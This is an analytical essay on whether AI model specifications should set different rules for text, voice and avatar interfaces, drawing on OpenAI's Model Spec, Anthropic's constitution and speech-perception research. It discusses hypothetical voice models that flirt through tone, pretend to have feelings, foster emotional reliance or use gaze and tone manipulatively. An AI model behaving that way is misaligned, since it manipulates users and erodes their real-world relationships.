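# Should an AI model follow different behaviour rules in text, voice and avatar form?

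## What a model specification governs, and what speech and a face add

A model specification, or spec, is a document in which an AI developer states how its model should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first Model Spec in 2024, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. Many models now hold spoken conversations as well as typed ones, and some products give them an animated face. One set of rules may not suit all of these forms.

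Suppose a user tells a model, "I think I'm falling in love with you." The model replies that such feelings can arise after many long conversations and are no cause for worry as long as the user's other relationships don't suffer. In text, this reply is kind and slightly flat. A voice model could say the same words softly and without delay, and an avatar could say them while smiling and holding the user's gaze. A person could take the text reply as a gentle no and the avatar's as something close to a yes.

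In the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) considers a nearly identical case, in which a user reports romantic feelings for the assistant. OpenAI approves a reply much like the one above and rejects one in which the assistant professes a special connection of its own. The underlying rule is that the model may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness" through undue familiarity or flirtation. The rule isn't limited to words, but the sample replies are transcripts that differ only in wording, so they don't show how to judge an approved sentence spoken in a flirtatious tone. The approved reply also ends in a smiling emoji, which a speech system can't pronounce, so a designer or the model has to convey it through a warmer voice or a smile, or drop it.

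### What the document covers

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The spec sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants, omits most of how OpenAI trains for it, and is written mainly for people. It covers the model, not the whole product. Usage policies are separate because they apply to customers. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a developer builds a bot named Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about the underlying model. OpenAI wants the model to comply because the developer's instruction outranks the user's question, but warns that a developer who uses the model's output to mislead people may be breaking the usage policies.

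A safeguard is a protection outside the model's own behaviour, such as a classifier (a program that sorts content into safe and unsafe) that cuts off a spoken reply. So when a voice product gives a bad answer, there may have been no rule against it, the model may not have learned the rule, or a safeguard may have missed it. The second problem is common, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match its spec, which it tries to write up to three months ahead of current behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on how companies train models on people's preferences, says this gap is part of what makes a spec valuable, because outsiders can compare what a model does with what its designers intended. It adds that a company that puts minimal effort into following an excellent spec can get very different results from one that works hard at following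 a mediocre spec. A spec is therefore good evidence of what a company intends for voice, but only weak evidence of how its voice models behave.

Companies also write these documents in different styles. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference could matter for speech, because someone has to think of a tone of voice before writing a rule about it, while a description of a character might extend to how that character sounds. Whether training carries it that far is an empirical question.

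### Who may change a rule

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Higher levels override lower ones.

- Root rules come only from the spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. Most are prohibitions. If two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction.
- System rules come from OpenAI, either in the spec or in a system message, and developers and users cannot change them.
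- Developer instructions come from the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models. The spec also contains some defaults at this level, which developers can explicitly override.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation. Defaults at this level, such as not lying, give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Guidelines are the weakest. Context alone can set them aside: a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

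OpenAI says it has a system level because rules may need to vary with the user's age or with the "surface" on which people meet the model. A voice product is a surface, so OpenAI could already add a voice-only rule at the system level without changing any root-level rules.

The tender reply to the lovestruck user could fall under a root rule or a guideline. The root rule bans escalating closeness. The guideline covers the model's general manner, which by default should be that of a colleague and not a close friend, though a user can shift this just by adopting a different tone. In typed chat, the user's tone comes from word choice, punctuation and emoji. In speech, a whisper is also a contextual cue. A soft answer to a whisper might therefore count as proper adaptation under the guideline or as escalation under the root rule, and the 2025 text does not specify where one ends and the other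 begins.

One passage in OpenAI's specification reads as though it was written with typed messages in mind. It ranks some material below the guidelines, with no authority, such as tool outputs, quoted text and "multimodal data", which includes audio. This could be taken to mean that a user's spoken request has no authority. That can't be the intention, because the model obeys spoken requests in OpenAI's voice examples. Presumably the aim is to stop the model from taking orders from a television in the background.

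OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and human agency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the five levels still describe it.

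OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and he objected to its calling them style guidance, because in his view neither is a stylistic preference. The same dispute can arise over tone of voice. If a tender tone is style, it should follow the user's preference, and a user in love presumably prefers tenderness. But if it is a form of emotional closeness, a rule like the 2025 ban applies whatever the user prefers.

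### What travels besides the words

Modality is the channel of an interaction, which can be text, voice or an avatar (a speaking character with a visible face or body). Delivery is how words are presented, as distinct from their content. In speech, much of delivery is prosody, which is the pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and emphasis of the voice. Prosody can turn "you're staying" from an order into a question. Latency is the delay between the end of one speaker's words and the start of the other's reply, and an extra half second can make "of course I like you" sound doubtful. A backchannel is a short sound, such as "mhmm", that a listener makes to show attention without taking the turn. An avatar adds facial expression, gaze and gesture.

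In text, emoji and capital letters convey some of what tone of voice does in speech, but the model writes them as characters, so they stay in the record for later readers. An ordinary transcript of a spoken conversation records the words but not the prosody. A reviewer or classifier that reads only transcripts could not tell the three replies to the lovestruck user apart.

### Three ways to build a voice system

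How much of the delivery a spec can govern depends on how the system is built. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three successive designs. When OpenAI launched the newest in July 2026, it kept the older two available in ChatGPT for features the new one lacked, such as live video.

The oldest design, called a cascaded system, chains three models together. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. This let people talk to the strongest text models, but the answers came slowly and information got lost between the models. Transcription removes the user's prosody, so when someone says "I'm fine" through tears, the language model receives only the words "I'm fine". Information is also lost in the reply, because the language model chooses only the words, and the text-to-speech model has to work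 out from the text how they should sound. Training the language model on a spec therefore shapes what the system says, but affects the delivery only indirectly, through wording and punctuation. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2025 by applying its instructions on the nuances of audio only to the mode that handles sound natively.

That mode uses a turn-based audio model. A single model takes in the user's speech as sound and produces sound in return, without having to convert it to text in between. The user's tone can therefore influence the reply, and the model itself generates the tone of its answer, so a developer can train it to sound more or less tender. This design handles timing badly. The model has to wait for the user to finish, and it detects the end of a turn by silence, so OpenAI concedes that a short pause or some background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment. People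 tend to pause when they are saying something difficult, which is a bad time to interrupt them. The model also can't murmur "mhmm" while the user is still speaking.

A full-duplex voice model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compares it to a telephone call and the older, turn-based design to a walkie-talkie. The research lab Kyutai released a full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-Live. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. It preserves tone in both input and output, as a turn-based audio model does, and also controls timing. The model itself now produces backchannels, interruptions and held silences, which were side effects of a silence detector in earlier designs. A developer could write a rule about how quickly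 the model should answer "I love you" and train the model to follow it.

GPT-Live combines this with delegation, in which the voice model hands harder tasks to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking while that model works in the background. The voice model then adds the result to the conversation. The effect on content is large. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* gives OpenAI's own figures for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting got 75.2 percent correct, against 0.7 percent for the turn-based model it replaced.

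Delegation also brings back part of the problem with the chain, because two models again produce one reply, one supplying much of the substance and the other the delivery. They share the conversation's context but run separately, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether that context includes the sound of the user's voice or only the words. If it includes only the words, the reasoning model has as little information about the user's tone as the language model in a cascaded system did. "I love you" probably needs no delegation, but at a high reasoning setting "Should I leave my husband for you?" might be delegated, and the tone of that question matters a great deal.

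Outside developers add another set of choices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* opened the model to other companies' products, with custom voices and delegation to the models and tools paired with it. In such a product, a company other than the one that trained the model may pick its voice. An avatar typically also involves separate software that animates the face. If that software adds a smile on its own, the model's training on the spec doesn't affect the smile.

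### What "different rules" could mean

People who want separate rules for voice or avatars may be asking for different principles, defaults or safeguards. Evidence that would justify one of these changes might not justify another.

A principle is a rule meant to hold everywhere, such as not encouraging a user to withdraw from other people. If principles differed by modality, a spec would forbid in one what it permits in another, regardless of what the user wants. For instance, it might let a text model play a romantic partner in a story at an adult's request but never let an avatar do so. This is the most demanding position, because its supporters have to show that speech or a face makes the conduct itself unacceptable, whatever settings or outside protections are in place.

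A default is behaviour that a spec prescribes unless a developer, a user or the context changes it. Defaults could differ between text, voice and avatar form while the underlying principle stays the same. For example, spoken replies might be shorter than written ones, as OpenAI's 2025 document already asks. A voice model might answer a declaration of love in an even tone unless the user has asked for something warmer. Evidence that listeners typically react differently from readers would be enough to justify such differences.

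The case for different safeguards depends on whether failures are more frequent in speech or harder to catch, and it doesn't require changing the spec. A company might run a classifier on the audio as well as the transcript, or build a way to stop a sentence halfway, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live.

Text and speech would follow different principles if the same conduct were allowed in one and forbidden in the other. A rule about pitch or accent does not by itself create such a difference. Text has no pitch, so a rule about pitch contradicts no rule for text, and it may apply a shared principle to something only speech has. The 2025 requirement that a speaking model keep to its preset voice is a rule of this kind.

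OpenAI's system level makes this harder to see from outside. A voice-only rule at that level looks like a fixed principle to users because they cannot change it, but OpenAI can switch it on or off for each product. Suppose such a rule required a voice model to keep an even tone with a user in love. It might be applying the same ban on escalating closeness that applies in text, or it could be forbidding a warmth that text users are allowed. An outsider can tell which only by checking what OpenAI permits in text.

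## What published specifications say about voice and video

OpenAI put most of its published rules for speech into one chapter of the October 2025 Model Spec, "Adapt to the user's modality", which it introduces as style guidelines for audio and video conversations. A few others appear elsewhere in the document. The version of 29 October 2026 replaced this text and dropped most of the detailed style guidance, so some of these rules may no longer be in force. They still show which parts of spoken delivery OpenAI thought needed their own rules, and which it left to rules written with text in mind.

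"Video" in this chapter means the user's camera feed, which users can share with the model in the more advanced voice mode. Every video example is about what the model sees. The chapter has no rules for a face that the model shows the user, so an avatar built on an OpenAI model in 2025 came under the general rules and the voice rules.

### The clauses and their authority

All but two of the clauses below are guidelines, the weakest of OpenAI's five levels.

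| Clause in the October 2025 Model Spec | Level | What OpenAI asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the preset voice | System | Speak only in the voice that the user or developer selected |
| Use accents respectfully | User | Do any accent on request, without caricature |
| Be concise and conversational | Guideline | Sound human and suitably emotional, and don't go on too long |
| Adapt length and structure to user objectives | Guideline | Take turns, and fit the answer to the question |
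| Handle interruptions gracefully | Guideline | Resume where the answer broke off; be polite about bad video |
| Respond appropriately to audio testing | Guideline | Recognise a microphone check |
| Avoid being condescending or patronizing | Guideline | Convey a fitting level of engagement through prosody |
| Don't make unprompted personal comments | Guideline | Don't remark on what the camera or microphone happens to pick up |

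OpenAI goes into most detail on accents. It wants the model to attempt any accent a user asks for, and it counts a refusal to explain cloud computing in a Mexican accent as an error. It also rejects an answer comparing the cloud to a tortilla factory, because this adds a stereotype the user didn't ask for. When a user asks about Mount Everest, the model should not adopt a Nepalese accent unprompted. If the user then requests one, the model should change only how it sounds and not start calling the user "my friend".

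In the accent clause, OpenAI writes that the model "should not change the way it speaks" during a conversation unless someone explicitly requests it. Taken literally, this means that a model speaking in a bright voice would have to keep doing so when a user starts to cry, because the user hasn't explicitly requested a change. Under two of the guidelines, the model's speech should suit the context and respond to shifts in tone, but the sentence is a user-level default, which outranks a guideline. OpenAI surely didn't intend this result. Its examples here are all about accents and characters, so the sentence is probably meant to stop the model from changing who it sounds like, not its emotional tone.

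In one of those examples the model is speaking as an old lady, and the user asks it to rephrase its question more intelligently. OpenAI wants longer words in the same old lady's voice and rejects a reply that switches to a man's. The preset-voice rule allows the old lady because the model may still vary its tone, pace and vocabulary within a human speaker's range. By the same logic, the model may do an impression of a celebrity but may not reproduce the celebrity's actual voice. The rule refers to a voice "selected by the user or developer", so the custom voices that OpenAI has offered to outside developers since September 2026 are consistent with it. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, but it probably had some harm in mind, because it placed the rule between one on privileged information and one on fairness, well away from the style guidelines.

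OpenAI favours short spoken answers but accepts long ones when the user's question calls for them. When a user asks whether the arcade game Asteroids Deluxe wasn't pretty much the same as Asteroids, OpenAI prefers a few chatty sentences to a three-paragraph history of the game. When a user is planning a thirtieth birthday party, the model should mention a few things to consider and offer more, presumably because nobody can skim a spoken list. But when a user asks for the causes of the First World War in detail, OpenAI approves an answer of several paragraphs and rejects a short summary. OpenAI also asks for shorter answers to casual questions in typed chat, though speech makes a short answer the more likely starting point.

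The clause on interruptions covers only those by the user. If the user interrupts to say goodbye to someone else, for example, the model should resume at the sentence where it stopped rather than restart its answer. OpenAI wrote the chapter for the two designs that preceded full-duplex models, so the chapter has no clause on when a model such as GPT-Live should interrupt, murmur "mhmm" or stay silent. Both older designs may soon be gone from ChatGPT. According to ADSLZone's *OpenAI lo confirma oficialmente* (2026), two long-standing tools, apparently the older voice modes, will disappear on 11 December 2026.

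The video examples are mostly about tact. If the picture is blurry and the user wants an Italian restaurant nearby, the model should answer without mentioning the picture. If the user points the camera at a black pug and asks its breed, the model should explain that it can't make the dog out, and not guess "bulldog". It should not tell a student to turn off a television in the background, or choose recipes to match the culture that a user's traditional clothes seem to indicate. A text model could make the same kinds of mistakes, but it has fewer opportunities because a typed message contains only what the user decided to type. When a user tests the microphone by saying "testing, testing", the model should confirm that it can hear them and not define the word "testing".

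### Speaking with feeling and pretending to feel

The clause on concise and conversational speech matters most for attachment. OpenAI asks for voice replies that are "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human". It had already been moving its product in that direction. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it upgraded advanced voice mode in June 2025 with subtler intonation, realistic pauses and emphases, and better expression of empathy and sarcasm.

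The instruction fits awkwardly with a user-level default on conversational sense. In the default's example, a user mentions feeling a bit sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model says cosmic rays have been getting it down too, and labels it "Pretending to have feelings". It also rejects a flat statement that the model is a language model without feelings. In the approved reply, the model says it is chugging along as always and would like to hear about the user.

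A voice model could speak those approved words with a catch in its throat. The transcript would be acceptable, but the listener would hear the claim that OpenAI rejected in writing. If "as if they are spoken by a human" covers that, a voice model is allowed to suggest feelings that a text model is not allowed to assert.

I don't think OpenAI has to be read that way.

A narrator can read a sad chapter in a sad voice without claiming to be sad. Similarly, emotion in a model's voice can fit the user's situation without reporting the model's own state. The line on prosody in the condescension clause supports this reading, since OpenAI asks there for a fitting level of "engagement", which is closer to attention than to feeling. On this narrower reading, OpenAI wants a soft "sorry that you're feeling down", but a sigh before "I'm chugging along" is a small pretence. Where the two readings conflict,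 the narrower one should apply, because the default against pretending has more authority than the guideline on emotive speech.

The condescension clause also shows how OpenAI's examples use punctuation to convey tone of voice. A user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. In one rejected reply, the model calls it a great "state", in quotation marks, before explaining that it is technically a commonwealth. A speaker would create the same effect by drawling the word slightly.

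### Whether a tender voice breaks the rule on real-world ties

The root-level section "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI added in October 2025, doesn't mention any modality. OpenAI's release notes describe it as discouraging "language or behavior" that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the model. Tone of voice is behaviour even where it isn't language, so the section plausibly covers it, though it is harder to tell whether a given tone breaks the rule.

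In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they are feeling a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the model says it is sorry to hear that, offers to talk about it or about something else, and asks what would help most. In the rejected reply, the model says it wishes it could be there to hold the user and that talking to them makes it so happy. A voice model could speak the approved words and still sound intimate, for example by murmuring them in a low voice.

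The section's ban on escalating closeness covers flirtation that the model initiates. People flirt with ordinary words, so a ban that covered only wording would miss most of it. If a user makes a plain remark about loneliness and the model answers in an intimate murmur, the model has initiated flirtation and broken the rule, even if its words are exactly those of the approved reply. A kind voice would not break the rule, because OpenAI commends that reply for providing warmth.

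If the user whispered first, the model seems to be allowed to whisper back, because the ban applies to closeness that the model initiates. A broader ban in the same section still forbids the model to enter "any kind of relationship" that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human company. That effect could take weeks to appear, so neither a transcript nor a recording of one evening would show whether the model had broken the broader ban.

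A developer that sells a companion app can tell the model to sound like a close friend, which overrides the guideline that it should sound like a colleague. The developer cannot override a root rule, so it cannot order the model to flirt unprompted. But it can choose the preset voice, and it might choose a breathy one. The model would then have to avoid sounding flirtatious in that voice. It could speak more briskly, but it could not switch to another voice.

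None of this is a formal contradiction. The instruction to speak emotively is a guideline, so it yields to the rule on real-world ties, which is a root rule. OpenAI also tells the model to disregard an instruction that conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher one. But OpenAI doesn't show where kindness in a voice becomes undue familiarity. Its accent examples contain bracketed stage directions, such as "in a realistic Italian accent", and it could have printed the same reply twice, once marked as gentle and once as seductive. The modality chapter uses these directions for accents, characters and a pause, but not for tenderness.

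Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the 2026 revision, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the lonely user has the same weakness, since hardly anyone needs a rule to see that "You are so special to me" goes too far.

### What changed after October 2025

OpenAI's voice rules developed alongside its products. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the first version, listed defaults that included expressing uncertainty and respecting length limits. OpenAI planned to use the spec to guide the researchers and trainers who shape models through human feedback. In its March 2026 account of the spec, OpenAI gives rules for multimodal interactions as an example of what it adds when models gain abilities or new products appear.

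The updates that followed the October 2025 text were about age. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, presented in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They include refusing to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers, and encouraging them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. The release notes for these two updates don't mention voice, and OpenAI announced no comparable set of rules for speech. The principles presumably apply to speech anyway, and the rule on immersive roleplay may matter more there, since a scene acted aloud is easier to get lost in than a typed one.

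The revision of 29 October 2026 may have made further changes. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't mention voice or list the style clauses OpenAI retired. OpenAI describes the modality chapter as style guidance, so it is an obvious candidate for cuts. The preset-voice rule and the section on real-world ties are not style guidance, so the note gives no reason to think OpenAI dropped them.

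There is a reasonable case for cutting the style clauses. OpenAI had explained in March that some of its rules compensate for models that can't reliably work out the right behaviour from general principles, and that such rules are becoming less necessary. A model that understands what a microphone check is doesn't need a clause about it. This argument doesn't extend to tenderness, because even a very capable model might not know how much of it OpenAI considers undue.

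Some of the new material is relevant to vocal delivery but doesn't mention it. Newsroom America reports added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, and there are strong norms about who may speak softly to whom. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might feel after further thought, and to raise the point where appropriate, but not to treat its own prediction as the user's decision. If a lonely user asks for a more tender voice, the model might gently ask whether this is helping. The passage would not justify quietly deciding that the user should have a colder voice.

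### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. The document has no section on spoken conversation or avatars. In it, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and reserves firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, so readers have to infer how it applies to delivery from its general account of honesty and care.

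Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. A frightened tone would pass this test in a warning about a real gas leak but fail it in a sales pitch for a subscription, regardless of the wording. Anthropic also counts misleading emphasis and framing as forms of deception. It presumably had written emphasis in mind, but a speaker can also mislead by stressing particular words in a true statement.

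Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and to help people who rely on it for emotional support find other support too. It lets Claude adapt its tone and take on personas, as an actor does, provided its underlying values stay the same. On these terms, a tender voice would be acceptable if a caring friend would use it, but not if its purpose were to keep the user coming back. This standard fits the lonely user's case more naturally than a list of prohibited phrases could, but it is harder to check from outside, because two listeners can agree on what they heard and still disagree about whether a caring friend would have sounded like that.

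OpenAI has similar general rules. In the 2025 text, OpenAI forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, "either directly or indirectly", and names psychological manipulation as one form of steering. OpenAI has also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them. A voice tuned to make it hard for users to say goodbye would go against that commitment even if the model's words never pressed them to stay.

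Kembery and colleagues found that little independent guidance exists on writing model specs at all, so developers have little outside help in deciding whether to spell out behaviour rules for speech.

### Which differences are style and which are principle

Most of the voice and video clauses set stylistic defaults. Those on length, turn-taking, interruptions and microphone checks are all guidelines, and a user can change most of these behaviours by talking differently. The accent clause is stricter, but its ban on caricature would make as much sense for a text model asked to write dialect. The advice about the blurry pug applies ordinary honesty to what the model sees through a camera.

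The preset-voice rule is the only hard rule among them, but it isn't a separate principle for speech. A text model can imitate a person's writing style, and a voice model can speak in that person's style if it keeps its preset voice. OpenAI also placed the rule at the system level rather than the root level. By October 2025 this was a real choice, because OpenAI had given the two levels different authority the month before.

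The bans on flirtation, manipulation and isolating relationships are principles, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic limits them to text. The request for emotion "as if" from a human comes closest to a different principle for speech. On the broad reading, it would make the rules looser for speech than for text by allowing a voice model to act out feelings that a text model may not claim.

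## Laboratory studies of how tone, timing and a face shape impressions

The importance of a model's ability to put feeling into its voice depends on what listeners get from a voice that readers don't get from the same words. Psychologists have studied this mainly with human speakers, and more recently with talking machines. In most of their experiments, people hear or watch a speaker for a few minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. Such experiments can show that delivery changes people's impressions of a speaker, but not that it causes lasting harm, and a good impression isn't harmful in itself. Whether delivery also changes people's opinions is a separate question.

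### Hearing a mind in a voice

In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) had 18 business students pitch themselves to the employer they most wanted to work for. Visitors to a Chicago science museum, 162 in all, played the employer. Each visitor watched one pitch on video, heard only the audio, or read a transcript, and rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the candidate seemed on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 0.91 among listeners and −0.70 among readers. Listeners were also more willing to hire the candidate, with an average of 4.34 out of 10, compared with 3.06 for readers.

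Transcribed speech often reads badly, which could have explained the difference. So in another experiment Schroeder and Epley added letters that the same students had written to the same employers. The letters did no better than the transcripts, and the recordings did better than both. They then had actors read the letters aloud, and listeners thought the writers were more intelligent than people who read the letters themselves did. The effect was the same when untrained volunteers read the letters aloud. Reading written text aloud is the part of this work closest to what a cascaded voice system does.

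Professional recruiters showed the same effect. The 19 or so who heard a pitch rated the candidate's intellect about two points out of ten higher than those who read one. The study had only 39 recruiters and three pitches, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to three.

Schroeder and Epley asked three groups of the candidates to predict how they would come across, and none foresaw that they would do better in speech. One group expected to do better in writing. People who draft behaviour rules by reading sample replies on a page may be just as bad at predicting what a voice will add.

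The two researchers think vocal variation best explains this. A speaker's pitch may rise with enthusiasm, and their pace may slow while they work something out, so a listener hears signs of thinking as it happens, while a reader sees only the finished sentence. The researchers compare this to movement, since people take varied motion as a sign that something is alive.

For *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) recorded volunteers defending their views on subjects such as abortion and the 2016 presidential candidates. Across three experiments with about 1,750 evaluators, those who disagreed with a speaker rated that speaker as more rational and refined when they heard the argument than when they read it. The effect on ratings of warmth and emotional depth was weaker. Among evaluators who agreed with the speaker, the medium made a difference in only some experiments.

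In a fourth experiment, the researchers ran transcripts of eight speakers through a text-to-speech program and told listeners that someone had read the words aloud. Among evaluators who disagreed with the speaker, the synthetic voice scored −0.04 for warmth and emotional depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.41 for the transcript and 0.37 for the speaker's real voice. The flat synthetic voice therefore made speakers seem colder than the transcript did, while their real voices did not make them seem warmer.

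The real voices varied in pitch more than twice as much as the synthetic ones and paused more. Schroeder and colleagues found that either difference could statistically account for the real voices' higher ratings. They couldn't separate the two effects because speakers who varied their pitch more also tended to pause more.

OpenAI worked on these same features in its June 2025 voice upgrade, presumably to make the voice more pleasant to listen to. If the findings carry over, the upgrade also made the voice seem to have more of a mind behind it, without any change in the words. There is some evidence that they do. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, found that people were more likely to think a human had composed a speech if they heard an actor read it aloud than if they read the text themselves, even when a computer had composed it.

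For attachment, the weak result on warmth matters as much as the strong one on intellect. These experiments better support the worry that a tender voice makes a machine seem clever than the more common worry that it makes a machine seem loving. But the speakers were promoting themselves or arguing about politics, not comforting a lonely person, and a voice might convey far more warmth if the speaker were trying to.

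Synthetic voices have improved a great deal since 2017, but listeners can still hear a difference between them and human voices. In May 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) announced the results of two experiments comparing real and computer-generated voices. The Max Planck Society's *Human or Machine?* reports that the generated voices sounded less human, and that listeners' judgements depended on their age and command of the language as well as the prosody and meaning of the speech. The same product may therefore sound like a person to one user and a machine to another, which makes it hard to set a single default for how human a voice should sound.

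### The gap before a reply

People answer each other quickly in conversation. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of ordinary conversation. The recordings covered ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were quickest at 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers slowest at 469. The most common gap overall was zero, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*.

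Later studies report different averages but don't change the overall finding much. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a much longer average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, though from only 62 exchanges. Users may differ in whether they take the same pause as cold or as ordinary politeness.

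The speed is surprising because speech takes a long time to prepare. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that planning and beginning an utterance takes over 600 milliseconds, three times the typical gap. So a listener has to predict how the other person's sentence will end and start preparing a reply before it does. A prompt answer is therefore evidence of attention. People in the ten-language data also confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, so a late answer can suggest reluctance.

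People also answered faster when the questioner was looking at them. An avatar that looks at the user while asking a question might hurry the answer in the same way. That would be harmless when the user is ordering a pizza, but less so when the avatar is asking whether to renew a subscription.

Machines have mostly been too slow to respond. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which slow agents and robots left people impatient or uncomfortable, and a wait of about five seconds could come across as a negative answer. Most of those studies used scripts, recordings or a hidden human operator. Maslych and colleagues wanted to know whether the findings held for agents capable of free-form conversation.

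In one virtual reality study, participants talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. Each character answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait it stood still, displayed a loading icon with a processing sound, or touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." Participants then rated its speed, competence and ability to hold their attention, whether it had made them feel awkward or scared, and whether they would talk to it again. Longer delays worsened the ratings, and waits beyond four seconds were the hardest to tolerate. The thinking gestures made the wait feel shorter and offset some of the effect on ratings, while the loading icon made no significant difference.

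Even the fastest character took about seven times as long to reply as the average person in the ten-language study. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slowness puts people off, but not that a model that answers in a fifth of a second feels closer than one that takes a second and a half. A faster reply probably does feel closer between humans, since Maslych and colleagues cite research in which faster replies signalled greater social connection.

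The same review describes studies in which users of typed chat preferred a chatbot that waited briefly over one that replied at once, because a short delay seemed more realistic. A developer who wants a natural rhythm therefore needs different default timing for text and speech, which is fairly uncontroversial.

The chin-touching raises a question of honesty because the researchers designed it to simulate deliberation, but had added the longer delays artificially. A loading icon would have been more candid, but it didn't help. A voice model can truthfully say "one moment" while another model works on the question, but saying "hmm" to cover a slow network is closer to what OpenAI's 2025 spec called pretending, although most people would forgive it.

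### Murmurs and nods

Backchannels should matter for the same reason as prompt replies, but the experiments with machines give a less tidy result.

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, built an avatar for conversations about everyday troubles and tested it on 36 young adults. A camera system guessed the user's emotion from their face, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini used the guess in writing a warm reply. The study compared two types of backchannel while the user talked, nodding alone and nodding with "mhm", and included a control condition. The type of backchannel had no significant effect on how much rapport or empathy people felt or how engaged they were. The researchers suggest that the content of the avatar's replies may matter more than how it listens.

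That may be right, but the design gave the murmurs little chance to help. The avatar produced them at random intervals averaging about seven seconds, a rate taken from recorded human conversations, regardless of what the user was saying. A human listener murmurs at the end of a thought or when the story takes a bad turn. Participants also had to click a button to start and finish speaking, unlike in a telephone call. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A full-duplex model that times its "mhmm" to the meaning of a sentence might do better, but Gedeus and colleagues did not test one.

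An earlier robot experiment supports the emphasis on content. In *Empathic Grounding*, Arjmand and colleagues (2024) compared a robot that gave neutral acknowledgements with one that responded to the emotion in people's words and faces. All nine people who met the responsive robot said it had listened to them, but only three of the eight who met the neutral one mentioned being heard. One person in the neutral group said, "I didn't really get the feeling it was listening as much as recording." The groups were tiny and a hidden operator controlled part of the conversation, but the gap is large and suggests that a bare "mhm" doesn't make people feel understood.

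Research on human listeners is also mixed. Gedeus and colleagues describe a study in which therapists who both nodded and murmured seemed the most empathic, while those who did only one seemed less empathic than those who did neither. They also cite research in which women tended to hear backchannels as signs of attention, while men were more likely to hear them as agreement or an attempt to control the conversation.

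People who write specs seem to have given that last difference too little thought. If a user tells a voice model, "So I've decided to stop taking the tablets," and the model murmurs "mhmm" before the user goes on, it may only be signalling that it is following, but the user may hear approval. This can't happen in a typed conversation, because a text model replies only once the message is complete and can object in its first sentence. The principle against endorsing a dangerous decision applies in both cases, but only a full-duplex model needs a default about when to hold back a murmur.

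### Adding a face

In the hiring experiment, seeing the candidate's face as well as hearing the voice had no measurable effect on impressions. Visitors who watched a pitch rated the candidate nearly the same as those who only heard it. Schroeder and colleagues got the same result in their three experiments on disagreement that included video.

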